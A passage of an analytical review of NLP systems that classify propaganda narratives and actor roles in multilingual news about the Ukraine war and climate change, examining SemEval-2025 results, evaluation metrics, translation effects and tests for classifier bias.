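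The paragraph scores are low, but sample F1 probably exaggerates the problem. More than half of the paragraphs have no label. If the scoring program had given a full point for each paragraph that XLM-R correctly left blank, the scores would almost certainly be much higher than 0.12, so it apparently gave no points for them. Macro F1, which doesn't have this problem, fell less, from 0.21 to 0.13 for the war and from 0.20 to 0.15 for climate change. Locating a narrative is clearly harder than detecting it somewhere in the article, but not three or four times as hard.

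Both kinds of model did relatively badly on the "Other" labels within a narrative, which is unsurprising because "Discrediting Ukraine: Other" can cover any attack on Ukraine that the analysts didn't think of. The weakest specific labels were those under "Russia is the Victim", "Blaming the war on others rather than the invader", "Downplaying climate change" and "Green policies are geopolitical instruments". The last has only 14 labelled paragraphs, but "Russia is the Victim" has 318, so a lack of examples can't be the whole reason.

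### Is the war harder than climate change?

Whether war or climate change narratives are easier to classify depends on the model and the level of detail. Fine-tuned XLM-R did slightly better on war sub-narratives than on climate change ones. The gap is larger when its results are compared with guessing, which works twice as well on climate change, perhaps partly because a single catch-all label covers most of the alarming climate articles.

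Several LLM systems identified broad narratives better in articles on climate change than in those on the war. On the development articles, Eljadiri and Nurbakova generally found a larger share of the climate narratives than of the war narratives, though they missed "Amplifying Climate Fears" completely. In tests by Nikolaidis and colleagues, Llama scored lower on the war, perhaps partly because it did poorly in Russian and the Russian articles all seem to be about the war.

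The clearest contrast comes from Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025), in *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned one BERT encoder per topic to propose a generous list of narratives, and GPT-4o then removed the wrong ones and chose the sub-narratives:

| F1 | Climate change | War |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives, GPT-4o alone | 0.227 | 0.301 |
| Narratives, BERT and GPT-4o | 0.600 | 0.326 |
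| Sub-narratives, GPT-4o alone | 0.158 | 0.187 |
| Sub-narratives, BERT and GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.200 |

BERT's proposals helped a great deal with climate narratives but hardly at all with war narratives, plausibly because articles about climate policy and articles about melting ice use different words, while the same article about a missile strike can praise Russia, discredit Ukraine or raise fears of a wider war. The exact size of the gap is unreliable, because the researchers calculated these figures after the competition, where their entries for English and Hindi narratives scored zero, and they don't specify which average they used.

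### Newer tests and unlisted narratives

As with roles, the shared-task systems use models from 2024 or earlier. Current LLMs should be better at recognising claims that an article only implies.

The more recent *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) covers messages instead of news articles. It compares several ways to label them with narratives from a fixed list. One measures how similar a message is in meaning to the narrative's description, and another uses a model to predict whether the message implies the description. Both were unsuitable because recognizing the narrative in many messages requires knowing the political context. The final method was therefore an LLM with a few labelled examples in the prompt. It reached an F1 of 0.82 for detecting whether a message contains any narrative.

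The LLM named the broadest category of narrative with a weighted F1 of 0.76 but a Matthews correlation coefficient of only 0.57, where 1 means perfect predictions and about 0 means guessing. Most of the messages contain no narrative, and weighted F1 gives common labels more weight, so these easy cases probably raise it, just as "Other" articles raise sample F1.

These methods can only find claims that someone has already put on the list. Nikolaidis and colleagues encourage researchers to develop methods that need no list, and plan to work on generating new labels automatically. They hope such methods would remove the dependence on human subjectivity. That seems too optimistic, because someone would still have to decide how similar two claims must be to count as one narrative, and which of the resulting groups deserve attention.

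Faye and colleagues suggest that their "no narrative" output could help to detect new narratives. On its own, this output couldn't distinguish a new narrative from an ordinary news report, and it was wrong about 72 articles with known narratives. Paragraphs that fit a narrative but none of its sub-narratives may be a more promising source. A program could group these by meaning, and an analyst could read the largest groups each month and add any missing labels. The classifier would first have to get better at finding these paragraphs, since their label, "Other", is among its weakest.

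### How systems explain the dominant narrative

The organisers give each system the dominant narrative and ask it to justify that narrative in up to 80 words. Annotators' explanations are mostly much shorter, averaging 34 tokens.

Tyagi and colleagues built one of the more transparent systems. It splits the article into sentences and retrieves the five closest in meaning to the dominant narrative, plus any others that are equally close to the sub-narrative. GPT-4o then receives these sentences with the label definitions, and must identify the central claims before justifying the narrative and sub-narrative. A tool could display the retrieved sentences next to the explanation so that users can check it.

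PATeam (Sun and colleagues) had the best average score over the five languages, 0.727. They fine-tuned Phi-4 on the annotators' explanations and on rewritten versions of the data, then trained it on pairs of explanations, one by an annotator and one by the model, to make the annotator's version more probable. KyuHyunChoi had the best score in English, 0.750, with a fine-tuned version of PEGASUS, a model designed for summarising.

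### What BERTScore measures

These scores are BERTScores. An encoder converts every token in the system's explanation and the annotator's explanation into a list of numbers. For each token in the system's text, the scoring program then finds the closest match in the annotator's text. The average similarity of these matches is the precision. Doing the same in the other direction gives the recall, and the F1 score combines the two. A system therefore gets credit for writing "hostility" where the annotator wrote "hatred".

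But it also gets credit for text that means the opposite. Suppose the annotator writes "Sanctions hurt Europe" and the system writes "Sanctions help Europe". With invented similarities of 0.95 for "sanctions", 0.80 for the two verbs and 0.95 for "Europe", the explanation scores 0.90. In the running example, a system could write that the article presents the West as a victim of Russian hostility. That would reverse the roles, but most of the words would have a close match in the correct explanation.

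The scores also fall in a very narrow range. In English, the baseline, an untrained Phi-3 model, scored 0.667, and the thirteen teams above it scored between 0.675 and 0.750. To interpret these differences, readers would need the scores of a useless explanation, such as one written for a different article, and of a second annotator's explanation. The official ranking includes neither. If a useless explanation scored 0.60, the winner's lead over the baseline would be substantial, but it still wouldn't show that its explanations are right.

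The results of Sun and colleagues suggest what the extra points represent. These are the averages over the five languages on their validation data:

| Version of Phi-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned on annotators' explanations | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recall didn't change, so the fine-tuned model covered no more of what the annotators had written. It only included less material that didn't match their text. The improvement could come entirely from shorter sentences and a style closer to the annotators'.

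Tyagi and colleagues report that definitions and retrieved sentences raised their average BERTScore from 0.63 to 0.69, and they describe the resulting explanations as more factually consistent. The scores can't support that description, because BERTScore doesn't compare the explanations with the article.

### Checking whether an explanation is right

Human checks of the explanations are rare. Sun and colleagues reviewed some of their system's output by hand and found grammatical errors, badly chosen words and repetitive, long-winded answers, but didn't count them. For the official ranking, no one judged whether the explanations were accurate.

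For *NarratEX Dataset*, Guimarães, Silvano and colleagues (2025) collected 1,056 articles in Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Russian, each with a dominant narrative and a human explanation. They propose two tasks, writing the explanation and inferring the dominant narrative from the explanation alone. The second task offers another way to test explanations, since one from which nobody could infer the narrative is clearly poor. But a system could pass this test by repeating the label. The annotator's explanation for "Killing Russian Culture" comes close to repeating the label when it describes Russia as a victim of Western Russophobia.

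The systems always receive the correct narrative, which is a bigger problem for practical use. In a real tool, a classifier that is often wrong would supply the narrative, and the LLM would still be prompted to justify it. The search for evidence would also return five sentences even if none of them supported the label. A fluent paragraph with quotations could then make a wrong label more convincing than it would be on its own.

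A developer could test for this by deliberately giving the system some wrong narratives and counting how often it invents a justification instead of answering that the article doesn't support the label. For the correct narratives, a reviewer could check whether each statement in the explanation appears in the article, and whether the explanation attributes the article's claims to the article. A developer would learn more about a system from a few hundred explanations checked this way than from its BERTScore.

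## Working in several languages

A developer who needs to cover several languages can train a separate model for each one, train one model on all of them, translate everything into English, or prompt an LLM with the original text. Teams in the 2025 shared task tried all four, and no approach was best in all five languages.

### The case for each approach

A separate model for each language can use an encoder built for that language, and odd labelling habits in one language can't affect the others. But each model learns only from the labelled articles in its own language, and many labels are rare even in the whole dataset.

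A single model trained on all the languages can learn from every article. A multilingual encoder such as XLM-R tends to give similar numbers to words with similar meanings, whatever the language. It could therefore learn from the Hindi articles, which have 196 "underdog" labels, to recognise underdogs in the Bulgarian articles, which have five.

Translating articles into English lets developers pool training data from different languages and use models that work best in English. But it adds a step that can go wrong. To assign roles to named entities, the system also has to find each name again in the translation.

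Prompting an LLM with the original text requires no training data or translation, but some languages take more computation to process. Hindi and English articles in the roles data average 530 and 571 words, yet Lv and colleagues report average lengths of 8,190 for their Hindi training examples and 1,646 for the English ones. They don't name the unit, but it is probably tokens, since many models split Hindi words into far more pieces than English words. An LLM's political leanings can also change with the language of the prompt.

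### Training on one language or on all five

Mahmoud and colleagues trained XLM-R to classify roles, first on each language separately and then on all five together. The last two columns below, calculated from their published precision and recall, show how many of the roles each model assigned were correct.

| Language | Names in training data | Micro F1, one language | Micro F1, all five | Correct roles, one language | Correct roles, all five |
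|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 252 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 46 of 427 | 43 of 89 |
| Bulgarian | 389 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 19 of 180 | 10 of 33 |
| English | 440 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 13 of 126 | 28 of 151 |
| Portuguese | 833 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 79 of 129 | 92 of 147 |
| Hindi | 1,347 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 138 of 403 | 152 of 470 |

The amount of data explains much of this. Joint training gave the Russian model 13 times as many examples, but the Hindi model only 2.4 times as many. Micro F1 rose most in Russian and hardly changed in Hindi.

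However, the joint model found three fewer correct Russian roles than the Russian-only model. The Russian-only model had assigned five roles to each name on average, and nearly all of them were wrong. Judging by the role counts for the whole shared task, giving every Russian name the five most common roles would produce a micro F1 of about 0.20, so the Russian-only model had learned almost nothing useful. In Bulgarian, joint training also raised precision and lowered recall, though the scores are very rough because there were only 30 test names. English is the clearest success among the three small languages, because the joint model found more than twice as many correct roles.

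The number of examples can't fully explain the differences in scores, since Portuguese had fewer examples than Hindi but scored much higher. Mahmoud and colleagues also list data quality, differences between the languages and the complexity of the mentions as possible reasons, but didn't test these separately.

GPT-4o also received the same kind of text in its original language, with English instructions. Its micro F1 with a single prompt was 0.34 in English and 0.45 in Bulgarian, well above the joint XLM-R. It scored slightly lower than XLM-R in Russian (0.47) and clearly lower in Portuguese (0.58) and Hindi (0.33), the two languages with the most training data. A developer with a few hundred labelled names in a language should therefore try a prompted LLM before training a model, especially as newer LLMs are likely to do better than GPT-4o.

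### Whether narrative features are shared across languages

Faye and colleagues of the NotMyNarrative team asked whether an encoder that learns to recognise a narrative in one language can recognise it in another. They trained two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, on all five languages, and then five more times with one language left out each time. For comparison, they trained encoders built for a single language or, for Bulgarian and Russian, for a few Slavic languages, using only the labelled articles in the language concerned. These are the F1 scores for sub-narratives on the development articles:

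| Model and training data | English | Portuguese | Hindi | Bulgarian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised encoder, this language only | 0.268 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| XLM-R, all five languages | 0.325 | 0.208 | 0.161 | 0.234 | 0.100 |
| XLM-R, the other four languages | 0.319 | 0.220 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.153 |
| mDeBERTa, all five languages | 0.309 | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
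| mDeBERTa, the other four languages | 0.249 | 0.206 | 0.097 | 0.226 | 0.133 |

In English, Bulgarian and Russian, XLM-R did better with no labelled articles in the target language than the specialised encoder did with them (third row). It must have learned something about the narratives that carries over across languages. The specialised encoders are different models from XLM-R, so some of the gap may come from the model rather than the data.

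Faye and colleagues conclude that XLM-R handles new languages better, while mDeBERTa makes better use of data in several languages. The scores in their table fit the first conclusion, since leaving the test language out of training lowers XLM-R's average from 0.21 to 0.20 and mDeBERTa's from 0.22 to 0.18. The second conclusion has weaker support, because their text gives average scores of 0.344 for mDeBERTa and 0.257 for XLM-R, but the scores in the table average only 0.22 and 0.21.

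They also suggest that XLM-R confuses Bulgarian with Russian and that Portuguese interferes with what it learns about other languages, because some scores rose when one of these languages was removed. The development set has only 32 to 41 articles per language, too few to support such detailed claims. For example, XLM-R's Hindi score fell further when Bulgarian was left out (to 0.069) than when Hindi itself was left out (to 0.128), most likely by chance.

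Blombach and colleagues trained their multilingual model, Narrlangen, on all five languages together. It didn't rank first in any of them, but its test scores stayed between 0.29 and 0.41. For a team that monitors several languages, this consistency may be more useful than ranking first in one.

### Translating everything into English

DUTIR and GATENLP both translated everything into English. DUTIR won on roles in English, Portuguese and Russian, and GATENLP won on narratives in the same three languages. In *Irapuarani at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Assis, de Azevedo and colleagues (2025) compared a multilingual encoder, translation followed by an English encoder, and a mixture of an encoder and an LLM. Translation worked most consistently across languages, though their system averaged only 0.18 on the test set.

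These results don't show that classifiers work better on translated text. DUTIR did slightly worse without translation in both English and Russian, but English articles don't need translating, so the English gain can only come from the training data, which translation had enlarged with articles from the other four languages. The Russian figure combines the benefit of more English training data with any harm from translating the test articles. The Russian difference was only four names, so it could also be chance.

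A team could separate the two effects by training one multilingual model on original and translated articles together, then testing it on both versions of the same Russian articles. Hindi would be an even better test, but Lv and colleagues didn't publish Hindi results without translation.

Translating the text first seems to work worst for Hindi. The three best teams on Hindi roles (QUST, TartanTritons and BERTastic) all seem to have worked with the original text, as did the three best on Hindi narratives. The systems that translated mostly did much worse. DUTIR came eighth on roles, and GATENLP scored 0.321 on narratives against the winner's 0.535. The system in *iLostTheCode at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Concas, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2025) also translates first, and scored 0.411 in Russian but 0.147 in Hindi. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the systems differ in many other ways,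 and some that used the original Hindi also did badly.

### What a translation can lose

A narrative should survive translation fairly well, because "The West wants to destroy Russia" is the same claim in any language. Connotation is more easily lost, so translation probably hurts the detection of loaded language or roles more.

Translation can remove terms that signal an article's position. The Russian government calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and outlets that follow its line avoid the word "war". One of the English articles in the roles data is headlined "Putin says what Russia needs to do to win special operation in Ukraine", without quotation marks around the term. If a Russian article used the same phrase and a translation program rendered it as "war", the English would be clear and natural, but the classifier would lose a strong clue about the article's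 viewpoint.

Other clues disappear even in a perfect translation. Russian has two ways to say "in Ukraine", *na Ukraine* and *v Ukraine*. The Ukrainian government prefers the second, which treats Ukraine like other countries. Russian state media use the first, though many Russian speakers also say *na* from habit. Both become "in Ukraine" in English. Translation can also suggest a political position that the original didn't. The ordinary Russian name for the Ukrainian capital has to become either "Kyiv" or "Kiev", and English readers may infer the writer's sympathies from the spelling.

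Translation can also lose irony. Suppose a Russian columnist writes that "our dear Western partners" have sent more peace-loving missiles. If a translation drops the quotation marks or replaces "peace-loving" with a word that makes more sense for missiles, mockery of the West could read as praise.

The automatic checks that teams use wouldn't catch most of these changes in wording. The DUTtask10 team (Du and colleagues) created extra training articles by translating articles into English and back again, and kept only the versions that scored as similar enough to the original in overall meaning. An article in which only "special operation" had changed to "war" would probably pass. A better check would be to collect about a hundred passages that depend on such wording, translate them, and count how often the classifier's answer changes.

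### Why the best team in one language can fail in another

Piskorski and colleagues list the official scores for each language. These are the results of some of the leading teams, with the exact match ratio for roles and sample F1 for narratives:

| Task and team | English | Portuguese | Russian | Bulgarian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles: DUTIR | 0.413 | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.508 | 0.294 |
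| Roles: PATeam | 0.383 | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.516 | 0.269 |
| Roles: QUST | 0.328 | 0.458 | 0.514 | 0.387 | 0.468 |
| Roles: BERTastic | 0.251 | 0.418 | 0.467 | 0.355 | 0.440 |
| Narratives: GATENLP | 0.438 | 0.480 | 0.518 | 0.416 | 0.321 |
| Narratives: PATeam | 0.339 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.460 | 0.218 |
| Narratives: Narrlangen | 0.344 | 0.291 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.385 |
| Narratives: DUTtask10 | 0.165 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.121 | 0.535 |

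Lv and colleagues blame DUTIR's poor Hindi result on the length of the articles, because their hardware limited them to 4,096 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with their method, since a Hindi article of 530 words should be about as long as an English one after translation and fit easily within the limit. The explanation works only if some of the Hindi text was never translated or the translations were very long. The system may instead have had trouble translating the Hindi or finding the names again afterwards. Hindi supplied 41% of the original training names, so a shortage of examples isn't the reason.

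Liu and colleagues of QUST suggest that the amount of training data explains why their system did well in Hindi and worse in English and Bulgarian. But they had almost as many names to train on in English (686) as in Russian (722), and scored 0.328 in English and 0.514 in Russian. They also scored lower in Hindi, where they placed first, than in Russian, where they placed second.

BERTastic, the XLM-R system of Mahmoud and colleagues, came third on fine-grained roles in Hindi. It had the best accuracy on the main roles, 78.5% against 76.9% for the next team, a difference of five names out of 316.

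Du and colleagues credit extra training data for DUTtask10's success on narratives in Hindi. They added about 1,500 altered Hindi articles, made by translating articles into another language and back and by replacing words with synonyms. They report that adding altered articles raised macro F1 on broad narratives from 0.167 to 0.521 in Hindi but by less than 0.02 in every other language. The training data for the other languages also included articles translated this way but none with synonyms swapped in, so the synonyms would have to account for most of the gain in Hindi. That would be surprising, since DUTIR gained little from synonyms on roles.

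There may be a simpler reason for part of the gain. Du and colleagues describe these figures as averages from cross-validation, in which they divided the enlarged data at random into ten parts and tested the model on each part in turn. Altered copies of the same article could then be in both the training data and the test data, which would make the scores too high. But this can't explain the official Hindi score, which comes from new articles. (The best Hindi figure in their table, 0.569, is also the same as their official test score, so it's unclear which data the table describes.)

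The number of labels per article probably matters as well. A system that always gives one correct sub-narrative scores 1.0 on an article with one label, but only 0.4 on an article with four. Hindi test articles have far fewer labels than Portuguese ones, so a system that gives few labels has a big advantage in Hindi. The gap is wider than in the training articles, which average 1.8 labels in Hindi and 3.0 in Portuguese.

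Kiousis (2025), in *IRNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, found a similar pattern with encoders trained on Hindi, English and Russian articles, which scored 0.515, 0.287 and 0.116 respectively. Giving few labels could contribute to both teams' results, but it can't explain a score as low as DUTtask10's 0.033 in Russian. One correct label per Russian article would typically earn about 0.5, so most of DUTtask10's Russian answers must have been wrong.

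### Why scores in two languages are not comparable

A higher score in Portuguese than in English doesn't mean that a system understands Portuguese better. For each of the six teams with the best averages on roles, English was the worst or second-worst language, although language models usually see far more English text than any other. The articles and their labels are a more likely cause. These figures come from the role counts and test-set statistics of Piskorski and colleagues:

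| | English | Portuguese | Russian | Bulgarian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist labels | 15% | 26% | 30% | 14% | 49% |
| Antagonist labels | 75% | 50% | 56% | 70% | 32% |
| Innocent labels | 10% | 24% | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Most common fine-grained role | Corrupt (10%) | Victim (22%) | Foreign adversary (18%) | Incompetent (13%) | Guardian (20%) |
| Narrative labels per test article | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

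Always guessing the most common fine-grained role would be correct about twice as often in Portuguese as in English. The pattern reverses for main roles, where labelling everyone an antagonist would score well in English and badly in Hindi. A system trained on English and applied to Hindi will therefore probably label too many characters as antagonists.

The topics and sources also differ between languages. The Russian articles seem to be only about the war, so a system that recognises the topic has about half as many narratives to choose from. Some of the Portuguese articles come from Brazil. Each language also had its own annotators.

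Comparing two systems on the same articles in one language avoids these problems. To compare languages, researchers could have professionals translate one set of articles into all five, then check that the labels still apply. Without such a set, a developer can at least report how much better a system does than simple guessing in each language. The average over the five languages, which Piskorski and colleagues also publish, is harder to use because it hides failures such as DUTIR's in Hindi.

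The dataset also lacks Ukrainian, Polish, German, French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, so it leaves out much of the coverage of the war and climate change. The Ukrainian Telegram posts from the 2025 competition on manipulation have labels for persuasion techniques, but not for these roles or narratives.

XLM-R can process Ukrainian, and the results of Faye and colleagues suggest that it could recognise some narratives in Ukrainian without Ukrainian training articles. But their test was easier than classifying ordinary Ukrainian news, because the articles in the held-out language came from the same project as the training articles and were chosen to fit the same list of narratives. A Ukrainian newspaper may mention the "special operation" mainly to mock it, and a classifier trained on pro-Kremlin articles that use the phrase could easily misclassify the mockery as support.

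## Bias in the classifiers and how to test for it

A classifier is biased if its mistakes affect one outlet, country or political camp more than another. Overall F1 can't be used to detect this, because a false alarm about a Ukrainian newspaper lowers the score as much as one about a Russian newspaper. Piskorski and colleagues warn that models trained on the 2025 data might be biased, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave checking the roles data for bias to future work. Developers who use either dataset therefore have to test for bias themselves.

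### Learning the outlet instead of the content

The easiest way to label thousands of articles is by their outlet's reputation, so that everything from RT counts as propaganda and everything from the BBC as reliable. A model can then predict these labels by recognising RT's house style or its spelling of place names, without learning anything about propaganda. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, points out that the test score is misleading whenever the two classes come from separate publishers. A bigger model or a larger dataset of the same kind doesn't solve this.

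An outlet's reputation is also a poor guide to what a particular page contains. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 pages that search engines returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders judged whether each page supported the narrative. A blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites flagged only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged didn't support the narrative. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and hurt Europe instead.

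Solopova, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts*, labelled 18,229 newspaper articles from the first weeks of the invasion by outlet alone. Their best model was a simple classifier on top of a multilingual BERT encoder:

| Test material | What differs from the training data | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
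| Newspaper articles | Nothing; the outlets are the same | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 40 French newspaper articles | Outlets and language | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 14,525 Telegram posts | Outlets and type of text | 0.58 | 0.17 |

(For the Telegram test, they had added French articles to the training data.)

Nearly all the new errors were texts wrongly labelled as pro-Kremlin. The model made this error on 19 of the 20 pro-Ukrainian French articles. On Telegram it made the error on 5,770 posts and missed only 212 pro-Kremlin posts. The kappa implies that the Telegram posts were split about evenly between the two sides, so the model must have labelled roughly four out of five Ukrainian posts as pro-Kremlin.

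Neither test isolates the effect of new outlets, because the language or the type of text changed too. Solopova and colleagues admit that BERT may have learned the style of the outlets. They have more confidence in their second model, which uses counts of features such as keywords and clause types, but its F1 also fell, from 0.87 to 0.50 on the French articles and 0.64 on Telegram. One of its strongest signs of a pro-Western article was a clause giving a reason, which seems to reflect house style more than a lack of propaganda. Adding Telegram posts to the training data brought BERT's F1 back to about 0.9, but the posts came from only eight channels, which the model could also have learned to recognise.

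*EUvsDisinfo* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) labels articles as disinformation if the EU's experts individually debunked them, and as trustworthy if the experts cited them as evidence. This avoids the crudest form of source labelling. But of the dataset's 2,946 publishers, 1,187 published the disinformation articles and 1,759 the trustworthy ones. These add up to the total, so no publisher is in both classes. Sputnik and RT alone supplied 27% of the disinformation.

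The best model, another multilingual BERT, had an average macro F1 of 0.83 over 14 languages. Leite and colleagues balanced their training and test data by language and class but not by outlet, so Sputnik articles were almost certainly in both sets. They report no test on unseen outlets, so we can't tell how far the score would drop on them.

A classifier could also use language as a shortcut in this dataset, since 92% of the Russian articles used in the experiment are disinformation but only 6% of the English ones are. A program that labelled every Russian article disinformation and every English one trustworthy would be right 93% of the time. Leite and colleagues sensibly scored each language separately, which exposes this shortcut. Their weakest model had a macro F1 of 0.49 in both languages, about the same as that program would get.

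### Testing on unseen outlets

*A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) describes a 2017 detector that worked well only on articles from the sources in its training data. It also describes a 2019 study that recommended testing detectors on outlets that were not in the training data.

Developers can reuse the method in *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021), which trains on a random 90% of the outlets of each type, tests on the remaining outlets, and repeats this five times. Repeating it matters because a single draw might leave only one outlet of a given type in the test data, and that outlet could be unusually easy or hard to classify. Developers should report the average score and the variation between draws, alongside the score on outlets seen in training.

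Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, designed stricter versions of this test. In earlier work, an encoder had distinguished articles by five propaganda sites from mainstream news about the war with 99.7% accuracy, which they treat as a warning sign. They therefore tried one split with new sources, one that trained on left-leaning newspapers and tested on right-leaning ones, and one that trained on highly credible newspapers and tested on less credible ones. The last two splits are a good way to check whether a detector mistakes a conservative paper or a tabloid for a propaganda site.

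Their results, however, give little evidence of the size of the drop. The accuracy of their text-only model fell from 79% on a random split to 21% on new sources. A program would also score 79% by labelling every article propaganda and 21% by labelling every article reliable, so the text-only model had apparently learned nothing useful in either case. Their preferred model, which also uses genre, topic and persuasion techniques, scored 78% on the random split, slightly worse than labelling every article propaganda.

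A propaganda classifier can also learn to rely on genre. An automatic genre classifier labelled more than 90% of the propaganda articles as opinion or satire, while the share of straight reporting was over six times as high among the mainstream articles. A test on unseen outlets should therefore include many angry opinion columns from reliable newspapers.

Because annotators could give two articles from one outlet different labels, the human labels in the 2025 shared task reduce the danger but don't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues kept each article entirely in either the training or the test data, but they don't describe doing the same for outlets.

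### Tying a role to a name

If most of the training articles that mention Russia cast it as the villain, a model can learn to label it "antagonist" wherever the name appears. In the roles data, fourteen names each occur more than 50 times among the annotated mentions, so the training and test articles almost certainly share them, and a model that has memorised their usual roles will score well.

A developer can give the classifier only the name. If the score hardly changes, the classifier makes little use of the article.

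The swap test is more precise. It exchanges two names in a sentence and leaves everything else the same, as in this invented pair:

| Sentence | Name to classify | Role that the text supports | Answer of a biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian forces shelled the power station, and Russian engineers worked all night to restore the heating. | Russian engineers | Protagonist | Antagonist |
| Russian forces shelled the power station, and Ukrainian engineers worked all night to restore the heating. | Ukrainian engineers | Protagonist | Protagonist |

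The engineers do the same thing in both sentences, so the difference must come from the names. One pair proves little, because a model can also be erratic. Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs, and in 30 of them the model changes the role it assigns to the engineers or their counterparts. If 26 of those changes put Russia in a worse light, the model is biased against Russia, but if only 16 do, it is just unstable.

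*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) showed each LLM 200 political statements five times, once with the name of each of four Austrian parties and once, as a control, with no party. Comparing the named versions with the control shows whether a model is too harsh on one party or too kind to another. For news on the war, a developer could create a similar control by replacing a country's name with "Country A" or the name of an invented country.

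The design comes from an earlier experiment in which human coders rated statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the far-right FPÖ's. The labels used to train a classifier may therefore already have this bias.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) reports a swap test with country names, using historical disputes instead of news. An LLM read a neutral description of an event and two national views of it, then chose one view, both or neither. With the correct country named next to each view, GPT-4o mini rejected both the American and the Chinese view as incorrect or misleading in 7% of cases. With the country names swapped, it rejected both in 43%. The rate rose from 26% to 76% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B.

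The names clearly affected the answers, but this isn't necessarily prejudice. After the swap, the prompt attributes the American view to China, so "misleading" is a defensible answer. The percentages also come from only 14 events, each tested three times.

A swap test for role classifiers should use sentences that remain plausible when the country names are swapped. "Russia annexed Crimea" is unsuitable because the swapped version is false, and a model may react to that. The developer also has to swap the capitals, leaders and nationalities that go with each name. In Russian, the developer has to adjust word endings and sometimes prepositions as well.

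Mahmoud and colleagues report no swap test for XLM-R or GPT-4o, so the size of this bias in their role classifiers is unknown. A model that passes the test may still label Russia an antagonist far more often than Ukraine in real articles, if the articles portray Russia that way.

### Mistaking a quotation or a rebuttal for support

An article can repeat a claim to promote, report or refute it. All three versions share most of their vocabulary, so a classifier that relies on the topic will flag them all.

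The SWARM dataset is well suited to studying this because its labels record whether a page supports a narrative. Pages that refute the narrative, report it neutrally or are unrelated to it are all labelled as not supporting it. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| LLM, zero-shot | Precision | Recall | Non-supporting pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
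| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.76 | About 160 of 1,795 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | About 100 of 1,795 |

About a third of GPT-5-nano's flags and a quarter of GPT-5.4's were wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano's false alarms were concentrated on narratives that a page can discuss factually without endorsing, such as the claims that Russia protects children from "gay propaganda" and that Western media censor important information. They don't count rebuttals separately, so the table doesn't show how often a model mistakes a fact-check for propaganda. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

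Human coders also flag too many pages. When two coders disagreed about a page, a third chose "doesn't support" in 62% of cases. In the first round of Polish labeling, coders flagged so many pages that the team had to repeat the coding.

The official scores in the 2025 shared task can't show this problem, because the guidelines label even the Portuguese report of the Russian ambassador's press conference on Bucha as "Discrediting Ukraine". A classifier that flags such reports is therefore scored as correct. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that label sets of this kind record which narrative a document raises, but not whether the document endorses it.

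Training on EUvsDisinfo could worsen this bias. Leite and colleagues kept only news outlets, which removed the fact-checking sites. The remaining data contain few trustworthy texts that repeat a false claim at length, although fact-checkers are among the most likely users of a detector trained on them.

To test for this error, a developer can write several versions of the same claim:

- Promoting it: "Kyiv staged the killings in Bucha to get more Western weapons."
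- Reporting it: "Russia's ambassador said that Kyiv had staged the killings in Bucha."
- Refuting it: "Satellite images disprove the claim that Kyiv staged the killings in Bucha."

If the tool's label means "promotes this narrative", only the first sentence should get it. A tool that tracks where a claim circulates could reasonably flag all three sentences, as long as its label is "mentions". Full articles are a harder test than single sentences because the rebuttal may come several paragraphs after the claim. A few hundred debunks from StopFake would be enough for this test, since almost every "promotes" label on them would be a false alarm.

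Tonneau and colleagues suggest asking the LLM for the passage that endorses the narrative, but haven't tested this. Rebuttals often quote the claim word for word, so the LLM could return the quotation. The prompt should also ask who makes the claim and whether the article supports it.

### Political leanings of LLMs as judges

LLMs learn from text that takes sides, and this could affect how they label articles. Much of the research, however, measures models' answers to questions about the war rather than how they label articles.

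*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models, all built on Google's Gemma 3, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models had to choose between opposing positions on ten contested subjects, such as Crimea and the killings in Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. This is a good reason not to infer a model's bias from the country it was adapted for, but it doesn't show how well any of the four would classify an article. A model could endorse the claim that Ukrainians and Russians are one people and still recognise it in an article, or it could treat the claim as fact and fail to report it as a narrative.

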